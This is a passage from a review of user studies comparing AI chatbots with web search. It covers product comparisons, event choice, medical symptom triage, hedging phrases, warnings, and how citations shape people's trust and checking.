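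The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison at once on the second and third pairs. All 19 got the second pair right and the third wrong, and only two sent a meaningful follow-up query on either pair. Among people with highlights who also started by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. They checked more where checking was useful, without becoming much more suspicious of correct answers.

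A second query helped because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right numbers. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The highlights also depend on errors having low probabilities, and Spatharioti and colleagues warn that training on human preferences can weaken this relationship. OpenAI did not make the probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

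Even with highlights, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. On average, the highlight group rated the tool's reliability and the experience slightly lower than the plain-text group did, but the differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not compare highlighting with other ways to signal uncertainty, such as citations or cautious wording.

### Larger samples and chatbots with sources

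The tools in the 2023 experiments gave no citations. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited sources in its answers, with ordinary Bing search on three types of task. People put in less effort with Bing Chat, had a better experience and found it no less credible.

Users in this study judged credibility themselves. In the car experiment, people judged the two tools equally reliable shortly after one of them had misled more than half its users. A chatbot can therefore keep a good credibility rating while giving wrong answers, so the rating alone doesn't show whether Bing Chat's users were right.

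A much larger experiment, reported in *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), does compare accuracy. Its 1,526 participants, a representative sample of the US population, used either ChatGPT or Google in a browser that recorded the sites they visited. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, a summary from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, where most of the researchers work, gives a final sample of 1,503 and names the product as ChatGPT but not the model version.

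Each participant had to choose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. They began with their assigned tool, ChatGPT or Google, but could visit other websites. ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to choose correctly, especially on theme parks, where relevant information was harder to find. On that task, 59% of ChatGPT users and 39% of Google users were right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

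This is the strongest of these results in favour of chatbots. It suggests that chatbots help most when a search user would have to find and combine scattered facts. But 41% of ChatGPT users chose the wrong park. Some may have followed a wrong answer, and others may have rejected or misapplied a right one, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of Google users. The institute's press release, *Generative KI auf dem Weg zum Shopping-Gatekeeper* (2025), concludes that people tend to trust a chatbot's recommendations without checking further. At most 12% of ChatGPT users could have checked the answer on another site. Google users, however, often have to open a page just to find an answer, and those who open one page and believe it have verified no more than someone who believes a chatbot.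 The 73% therefore does not measure how many Google users checked their answers.

Participants still said they preferred Google for future searches, which the institute attributes partly to habit and to trust in search engines. This preference is compatible with the higher satisfaction ratings for chatbots elsewhere, since people can enjoy using a chatbot for one task and still want Google for the next. In *From Search to Dialogue* (Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues, 2026), for example, 120 people used both ChatGPT and Google for everyday learning and were more satisfied with ChatGPT, though satisfaction ratings don't measure how much people remember afterwards.

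### Finding an event to attend

Shopping for something enjoyable differs from looking up a fact because there is no single right answer and people may not know what they want until they see it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) tested this kind of shopping. In March and April 2026, 362 residents of New York and New Jersey were asked to choose one event from a catalogue of about 4,000 taken from Ticketmaster.

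The study compared a chatbot with a shop's search page, not with web search. One group could filter events using a keyword box and drop-down menus for date and type. Another had only the chatbot, and a third had both. The chatbot could recommend only events from the catalogue. One language model turned each message into a short query, the system found the events whose descriptions were closest in meaning to it, and another model wrote a reply to go with the list.

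Allu and Kagan measured how much people valued their chosen event by having them choose repeatedly between a ticket and a sum of money, from $0 to $50. One in 20 participants then received what they had picked in one randomly selected choice. This rewards honesty, because someone who exaggerates how much they want the ticket may miss out on money they would have preferred.

| | Filters only | Chatbot only | Both |
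|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

People with only the chatbot took longer than those with only filters and were less satisfied with the event and the search. They also valued their events less on average, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The difference in value between the chatbot group and the group with both tools is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.024).

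The group with both the chatbot and filters did about as well as the group with only filters on every main measure, so adding an optional chatbot did no detectable harm. This does not necessarily mean people used the two together successfully, because 51% of those with both used only the filters.

The chatbot did worst with the 35% of participants who said afterwards that they had started with no particular event in mind. In this group, chatbot users valued their choices $15.89 less than similar people using filters, and $21.14 less than those with both tools. Allu and Kagan found no significant difference for people looking for something specific, but there were only about 65 of them across the three groups, too few to establish that a chatbot serves them just as well.

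Allu and Kagan offer two explanations. They call the first an "echo chamber", meaning that people could only ask the chatbot for things they had already thought of, and it returned more of the same. One person asked for "food related events", although the catalogue contained only music, sports, and arts and theatre, which a drop-down menu would have shown immediately. Filter users could also move from music to theatre with a click, while chatbot users had to think of theatre and write a new request.

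The other explanation is "prompting fatigue". Typing and waiting took an estimated 36.8% of the time in the chatbot group, compared with 2.6% with filters. Allu and Kagan argue that this left people with less patience for looking through the results, so they often settled for something near the top. The chatbot listed the closest matches to the query first, but for a request like "something fun this weekend", that order is a poor guide to which event a person would enjoy most.

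Because the experiment assigned interfaces at random, it shows that the chatbot caused narrower searches and more time spent typing and waiting. It doesn't show that the narrower searches or the extra time caused people to choose events they valued less. Allu and Kagan point out that someone who picked an early result may have been tired, or may have correctly judged that nothing better was further down.

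The chatbot's search method may also partly explain its poor results. Allu and Kagan checked that all three interfaces returned the same events for the same queries, but their test queries used the name and date of a particular event, so the check did not cover vague requests, where the chatbot did worst. They found no significant difference between the three models they used to write the replies, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but all three received the same list of events, so a newer model could only describe that list differently. A chatbot that asked what the person liked, or ran several searches itself, might do better.

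### When chatbots are faster, more pleasant and as accurate

The evidence that chatbots save time is strongest for questions that require a search user to find and combine facts from several pages. Chatbots did not save time when people browsed events, because choosing from a menu was quicker than writing a request. The savings in the 2023 experiments may be larger than people would get now. The search tools in those experiments returned links, whereas Grossman and colleagues found that Google showed an AI summary above the results for about half of real users' queries in December 2025.

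People could have used some of the time they saved to check answers. In Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment, the groups with highlights took longer because more people sent another query, and they got more answers right. A fair comparison of speed would measure how long people take to reach an answer they have good reason to believe, which none of these experiments does.

People usually found the chatbot more pleasant for looking up facts and comparing products. They found it less pleasant for browsing events, where they could see for themselves whether the results appealed to them. A wrong answer to a factual question can be just as satisfying as a right one if the person never finds out it is wrong.

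Whether a chatbot looks as accurate as a search engine depends on how many of the questions it gets wrong. In the car experiment, one question in five was the difficult one, and average accuracy over all five was about 86% for the GPT-3.5 tool and 92% for Bing. If the difficult question had come up once in twenty questions and everything else had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 93% and 92%. The two tools would look equally good, even though more than half of the people with the GPT-3.5 tool would still get the difficult question wrong, and everyone who saw the model's error would still accept it.

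A current chatbot that searches the web would probably give the right cargo space for the 4Runner, but its users' average score could hide other mistakes in the same way.

Two groups with the same average can also make different kinds of mistakes. In the car experiment, people using Bing were wrong about equally often on the easy and difficult pairs. People using GPT-3.5 rarely made mistakes on the easy pairs, but more than half of them made the same mistake about the 4Runner. Spatharioti and colleagues had set the tool to give identical replies to identical queries, so people who pasted in the same question got the same wrong answer. Commercial chatbots vary their replies more, so their users would share the same wrong answer less consistently. But when two people get the same answer from the same chatbot, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if each had found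 it on a different website.

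## Deciding what to do about symptoms

In the car experiment, the question contained everything the tool needed, but someone with a stomach ache has to decide which details to mention without knowing which ones a doctor would ask about. They then have to decide what to do, which may matter more than naming the illness. Most of the evidence on symptoms and medical questions comes from single-session experiments, while surveys and interviews add what people say they do with health advice in their own lives.

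Web search is not an especially safe alternative. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can list severe or unlikely conditions first and make people more anxious about their health.

### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home. This was mostly Google, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

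Doctors helped write ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother feels constantly exhausted and out of breath. Each scenario gave symptoms, medical history and some details of the person's life. Participants had to say what the illness might be and choose what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided in advance which choices were right.

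heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the results for the comparison group:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested without users (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People with their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and about equal at choosing what to do. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming a condition, but for choosing what to do, which affects a patient more directly, they show only that chatbots didn't help. More than half the people in every group chose the wrong course of action.

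The comparison group also chose their own sources, and some may have relied on what they already knew. The 47% is therefore a fair estimate of how people manage when they aren't given a chatbot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of web search.

In the tests without users, the researchers entered the full scenario, and the models scored 94.9%. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that comparing this score with the users' score is somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote the queries. Her objection is reasonable if readers take 94.9% as the score an ordinary user should have reached, but it matters less if they take it only as evidence that the models had the medical knowledge.

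The models were much worse at recommending what to do. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that two of them recommended the right course of action in 48.8% and 55.5% of cases, which puts the third at about 65%. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone wrong. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested to the *New York Times* that this is because the models train mainly on textbooks and case reports, and get little of the practical experience that teaches doctors to judge urgency.

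### Where the conversations went wrong

According to heise, the chatbots named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of conversations with participants. The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% therefore happened in two stages. Some of it came before the chatbot answered, when users described the problem, and the rest came afterwards, when users had been told a correct condition but didn't give it as their answer. At least 30% of chatbot users did the latter, since even the least successful chatbot named a correct condition in 65% of conversations and at most 34.5% of users did.

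The first kind of loss occurred in a scenario about gallstones. A participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The scenario included these details, and they would probably have led to the right diagnosis.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, and both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room.

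The word "suddenly" was medically relevant, so the first user left something out. But GPT-4o's second reply listed neck stiffness and sensitivity to light among the reasons for alarm, and both were in the first message. A doctor who heard the first description could have asked how quickly the headache began. GPT-4o's first reply didn't include that question, and the user had no reason to think the speed mattered.

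Bean and colleagues read only about 30 conversations closely. The *New York Times* reports that users' omissions seemed to explain the mistakes about half the time. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that the models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. The sample is large enough to show that both problems occur, but too small to estimate how much each contributes.

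The second kind of loss, underreliance, is more surprising. Many people here received a right answer and didn't use it, whereas everyone who received a wrong answer in the car experiment followed it. The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. The tool in the car experiment named one car, but *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how these chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Someone who picks the wrong illness from such a reply rejects a right answer and adopts a wrong one at the same time.

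Anne Reinhardt of LMU Munich told heise that many people quickly trust AI answers about health because the answers are easy to get and sound convincing. That may explain why a person accepts indigestion as the cause of gallstone pain, but not why a person passes over the correct illness in an equally fluent reply. Recognizing the correct illness requires some way to tell which suggestion fits, and most participants had no medical training.

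These losses are hard to detect without real users. Heise reports that in 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on multiple-choice questions from medical exams than people did when using them. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, another common way to test chatbots, but the simulations didn't predict the failures either.

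### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

The experiment took place a year or more before its publication, and companies have since replaced the models. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing the company's internal data, told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions and make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. The spokesperson also said that the current models ask a follow-up question about six times as often as the earlier version. That change addresses the first kind of loss, and Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, had said that chatbots should ask such questions.

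A Google trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that questions help. The researchers recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Participants described their own symptoms, which answers one criticism of the Oxford study, that people may behave differently when an illness is made up. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

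The basic version was only told to stick to health, so the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. Two versions worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. One asked every question whatever the replies, and the other could skip irrelevant ones. The last two versions came up with their own questions. All five ended with a list of possible diagnoses.

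About 1,200 participants reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, and the researchers had clinicians assess 517 of these cases. A chatbot's list of possible diagnoses counted as correct if one of the first five matched the reported diagnosis. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% for versions that asked standard medical questions and 72.1% for those that made up their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions apparently matters more than following a particular script.

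The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than lists that clinicians wrote from the same transcripts. But these clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor.

The 72% to 78% is more comparable with the 65% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the chatbot named a correct condition than with the Oxford study's 34.5%, because both ranges describe what the chatbot offered. The comparison is still loose, since the illnesses and the marking were different. Breda and colleagues had no search group, and their accuracy figures don't show what participants believed after reading the list or whether they chose the right care. A better interview could get users to leave out less information without changing what they conclude from the chatbot's answer.

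Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested how well newer models judge urgency. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases, while the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's medical helpline, underestimated the urgency of one. The chatbots sometimes overestimated urgency, advising emergency care for a kidney infection. These results are encouraging, but the test had only ten cases and no patients, and the Oxford study shows that such tests can reveal little about use by real people.

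Newer models also still answer when they should first ask for more information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message and checked whether the model noticed. In one example, a woman six weeks after giving birth asked for a three-month plan for mild postnatal depression. GPT-5.5 gave a full plan in stages without asking for the missing details. The example comes from a list of failures, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

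The same study gives a reason for caution about improvements that companies measure with AI graders. A panel of its author and two clinicians judged 23 of 50 replies inappropriate. As a grader, GPT-5.5 passed 16 of those 23, and the strictest of the four AI graders passed 10.

What patients go on to do is harder to study. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that the evidence on symptom advice rests largely on what people say they intend to do. Cotte and colleagues looked at actual care, in a study that Cheng (2026) summarises for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. They found that a dedicated symptom-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of healthcare, though a general chatbot may work quite differently. AppleInsider's *New Apple health study* (2026)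 reported that in November 2026 Apple began a year-long study of how people trust AI and use it for health advice.

### Chatbots that say they are unsure

A chatbot could also help users by saying when it might be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 people in the United States. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the study is now much more useful for understanding how people react to wording than for judging how often a chatbot is right.

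Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw written answers from an "AI system A", which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The first group saw answers without expressions of uncertainty. Half the answers shown to the second group began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to the third began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

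Everyone could also use other sources. People without AI reported searching the internet for about 93% of questions, so they are roughly a web search group.

| Estimated share of questions | No AI | Plain AI answers | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
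| Reported doing their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

People given plain AI answers did worse overall than people without AI and took longer (2.13 minutes per question, compared with 1.57), but they were just as confident in their final answers. When the AI was wrong, 33.0% of their answers were correct, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When it was right, 88.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 77.9% for people without AI.

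The overall loss in accuracy depends on the researchers' choice to make the AI wrong half the time. A correct AI answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 75% of the time. At 90%, it would raise accuracy by about six points, even though people would still be just as likely to follow each wrong answer. Today's chatbots are probably right more than 75% of the time on many medical questions, but the Oxford study suggests that they may not be on whether to call an ambulance.

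The phrase "I'm not sure" made people agree with the AI less and brought their accuracy close to that of the group without AI. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from questions the AI got wrong, where people who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers were 52.0% accurate when the phrase appeared and 43.6% accurate when it didn't. When the AI was right, their accuracy was only about three points lower with the phrase.

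The researchers added the hedging phrases at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The phrases still worked because people had been trusting a poor source too much, and almost anything that made them more careful would have helped. With a chatbot that is usually right, random hedging could do more harm than good. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should do better, as the coloured highlights did in the car experiment. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hedges that models produced on their own were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

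Hedging also led to somewhat more checking. The "I'm not sure" group reported doing their own search on 34.1% of hedged questions and 23.0% of the others. The difference in searching between the hedged groups and the plain group could be due to chance, and even with hedging, people who saw AI answers searched far less than people without AI.

Participants who saw "I'm not sure" rated the system about as trustworthy as the plain group did, but they were less willing to use it again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company that adds such wording may therefore improve its users' accuracy but make its product less popular.

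### Warnings before use

Most chatbots carry a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested more detailed warnings on 500 people in the United States. One group saw only the general warning. The other four groups first read cards about particular risks, with an example of a bad reply and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or health risks, and half of these participants also read about how language models produce such problems.

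Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, with replies GPT-5.2 generated in January 2026. Afterwards, they rated how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot and using traditional web search for each of five health tasks.

People preferred search to chatbots most strongly for medical questions, such as what a test result means. Emotional companionship was the only task for which they consistently preferred a chatbot. Detailed warnings moved people further towards search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition such as arthritis, but had no clear effect on preferences for companionship or advice about healthy living.

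Detailed warnings also lowered general trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

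Without the cards, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Zhou and colleagues call this a correction, which is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had to judge whether a reply was right, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have caught more errors or avoided good advice. The Oxford participants might have been warier of the chatbot if they had read these cards, but they still wouldn't have known to mention where the pain was.

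### What people say they do with health advice

Survey findings are less alarming than the experimental results, but also less certain. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, of whom 291 used search engines for health information and 63 used chatbots. Of the chatbot users, 12 said they cross-checked the chatbot's answers and 30 said they followed its advice. Both shares were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

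The low rate of checking is only weak evidence of overreliance, because people also acted on the advice less often. Someone who asks a chatbot out of curiosity and then does nothing has little reason to check. Still, the two counts imply that at least 18 of the 63 chatbot users followed advice without cross-checking it, and possibly all 30 who followed advice failed to check it. With so few chatbot users, the true rate of checking among similar people could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 30%.

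People rated the quality and trustworthiness of the different sources about the same, so a general distrust of chatbots doesn't seem to explain the differences in what they did. The survey relied on respondents' memory, and it is now out of date as a guide to how many people ask chatbots about health. A more recent poll that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year.

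Other surveys found people acting on chatbots' advice in more serious ways. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, by Wardle, Urbani and Wang, describes a survey of 2,406 people in the United States, about a fifth of whom had used ChatGPT for health information. Of these users, 35.6% had asked for a referral because of what it told them and 31% had changed their medication. A referral at least involves a doctor before treatment. The figures don't show how many of the people who changed their medication spoke to a doctor first, or how many would have made the same change after a web search.

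Wardle and colleagues also watched 27 people look up health questions in the summer and autumn of 2024, asking them to think aloud. Each person used Google, ChatGPT (usually with GPT-3.5) and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to find out whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and then to research a question of their own. Many skipped Google's AI summary and went to the ordinary results. They used ChatGPT to simplify complicated subjects or to find better words for a search, even when they doubted its accuracy and didn't know where its information came from.

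## How citations change trust in AI answers

Chatbots that search the web now usually cite their sources with small links next to a sentence or at the end of the reply. Readers can open a link to check the claim, or take its presence as a sign that the answer is sound. Most studies of this choice are single-session experiments with AI answers, and few include a comparison group using web search.

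### The same text with different labels

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) first measured how often people see AI answers in search results. They ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in October and November 2024. AI summaries appeared for 42% of the queries in the United States. Across all seven countries, they appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website.

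In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) repeated the queries in 2025, and the US figure rose to 67%. The queries were the same, so the increase came from changes Google made. The share of Covid queries with a summary rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the Covid summaries showed references, compared with 92% of summaries on other subjects. The follow-up relies on the earlier experiment for the effect of references on trust.

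Li and Aral ran that experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, and published their plan beforehand. Each person read answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI summaries, which they had collected in January 2024, when the feature was still a trial running on several Google models.

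The researchers told one group that AI had written the answers and another group that it hadn't. The second group saw the same text in the kind of box Google uses for web page extracts. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

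This design gives both groups the same information, which a comparison of live products can't do. But the "traditional search" group didn't search for anything or choose between links. The experiment therefore tests the effect of believing that AI wrote a text, which is only part of the difference between a chatbot and a search engine.

Four more groups saw the AI answers with an extra feature. The table compares each group with the people who saw plain AI answers without links.

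| Group | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Text presented as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with a helpfulness score from users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer after an explanation of how the feature works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but their evidence is weak. The 0.04-point difference in trust is significant in their main analysis, where they treat each person's nine ratings as independent. When they randomly reassigned people to the groups 500 times, about 27% of the reassignments produced a difference at least this large. The difference in willingness to share was significant in the same reassignment test (p = 0.024).

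The AI label clearly lowered trust for only one of the nine topics, inflation. That answer wrongly listed measures against deflation, such as higher government spending, as ways to fight inflation. People may be quicker to doubt an odd answer if they think AI wrote it, but with nine topics, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

### Links raise trust even when they are bad

Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, the same as if one rating in eleven had gone up by a full point. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for people who had not worked in technology.

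Li and Aral then tested whether trust depended on the quality of the links. In some of the answers, they replaced one link with a broken link (on five topics) or a working link to an irrelevant page (on two). They left out the other two topics because Google's own references for them were already faulty. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could be due to chance.

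This supports their conclusion that even wrong or invented links raise trust, at least when one link is bad and the text stays the same. It doesn't show that people would fail to notice if all of an answer's links were useless.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that answered using GPT-4. For some participants, the site searched Google for pages related to the finished answer and attached one or five of them as citations. For others, it attached unrelated pages from earlier participants' questions.

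Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When participants checked a random citation by hovering over it to see the web address, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, and the difference could be due to chance. A random citation therefore seems to lose its benefit once someone checks it. This conclusion is tentative because there were few such cases and participants chose what to check.

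### Highlighting, user ratings and time spent

In Li and Aral's highlighting group, green marked statements backed by a valid source and orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply that the version with both colours hardly changed trust.

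Li and Aral's experiment can't establish their claim that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, because no answer had only green (high-confidence) highlighting. Lower trust may also have been the right response to the statements in orange, which signaled low confidence. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting doubtful numbers led to better choices, but Li and Aral's participants had no decision to make.

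People saw a helpfulness score, presented as the percentage of users who had found the information helpful. Li and Aral drew the number at random, either between 65% and 95% or between 5% and 35%. The low scores reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with the high ones, although both were unrelated to the answer's quality.

For each extra point of trust in an answer, people spent about one second less on it and clicked slightly more. Li and Aral suggest that people who trust an answer may look at it less critically. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time or clicks, and the click counts included clicks made to fill in the ratings. Most of the AI groups had no links to click on.

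On each page, people whose AI answers had links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks than people with plain AI answers. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, that is only one for every three answers. The extra time and clicks came mostly at the start and faded over the nine questions. People apparently lose interest in citations within a quarter of an hour, though either boredom or growing trust could explain this.

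### How often people open citations

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that included citations. About 42% of the people who saw citations did this at least once.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use the July 2025 versions of nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, which should have encouraged checking. Even so, the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were only about 22% and 12%, both for ChatGPT. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references.

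The 12% is more worrying if it is a percentage of answers than if it is a percentage of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about one per answer, which might be a reasonable check. If they clicked in 12% of answers, they accepted or rejected about seven out of eight answers without opening anything. Either figure is a rough guide because there were only 12 students.

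*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) studied longer conversations. In it, 372 people used a chatbot running on Perplexity's Sonar Pro to write a short essay on a policy question. They had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources. Each reply contained about five citations, but people opened fewer than one source per message on average.

He and Liu also compared four ways of showing sources. In one, a card with an extract appeared when the user pointed at a citation. People using this design opened a source only 1.2 times in the session and spent 23 seconds reading sources, yet they cited 5.4 sources in their essays. They can't have read most of the pages they cited, though they may have read the extracts. When the source details were hidden behind a button, people opened sources 4.5 times and read them for 69 seconds, perhaps because they could learn little about a source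 without clicking.

The citation design made no significant difference to trust. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) also found that how a chatbot displayed its citations had little effect on how credible people considered it, although a sidebar of sources made them agree more with claims about the topic.

People rarely open the sources that AI summaries cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary led to a click on a cited source.

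### Why people leave citations unopened

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, asked 20 people at a London university to think aloud while using Microsoft's GPT-4-based Copilot in the Edge browser. Thinking aloud can reveal people's thoughts, which click logs don't show. Participants looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

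Participants knew that chatbots can invent facts, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. But when Copilot gave citations, they worried less about accuracy and often felt no need to look further. One said that if the answer gave them what they needed, "I don't want to spend more time on it." Seymour and colleagues suggest this may be because students are used to academic papers, where citations are normally accurate.

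One participant asked about the drawbacks of thyme and judged a cited site to be reliable because its address ended in ".org.uk" and it seemed to belong to the health service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the participant found that it offered a course called "Sage and Thyme" on talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical, but began to wonder. Without the interviewer's question, the participant would probably have accepted the citation as good evidence.

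Many participants said they would check Copilot's answers with a search engine, although Copilot gets information from Bing. A search can still find pages that Copilot left out or misread. It is a weaker check if it leads back to the page Copilot used, because a mistake on that page would seem to be confirmed by two sources.

### Not every answer needs checking

One defence of citations is that they let readers check answers, and that nobody needs to check everything. Someone who wants to know why leaves change colour, for example, loses little by believing a slightly wrong answer. Aral and colleagues found that bad links raise trust, but they still want more precise citations, with each important claim linked directly to the passage that supports it.

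People say they check AI answers selectively. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2025, all of whom used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, and 39% said an important or high-stakes subject was a reason to check. This is compatible with the low rates in the logs, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes".

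Warren and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people who checked sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

Selective checking works only if people pick the right answers. Checking answers when the stakes are high is sensible, but relying on whether an answer seems suspicious is much less reliable, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, possibly because they checked the ones they already doubted.

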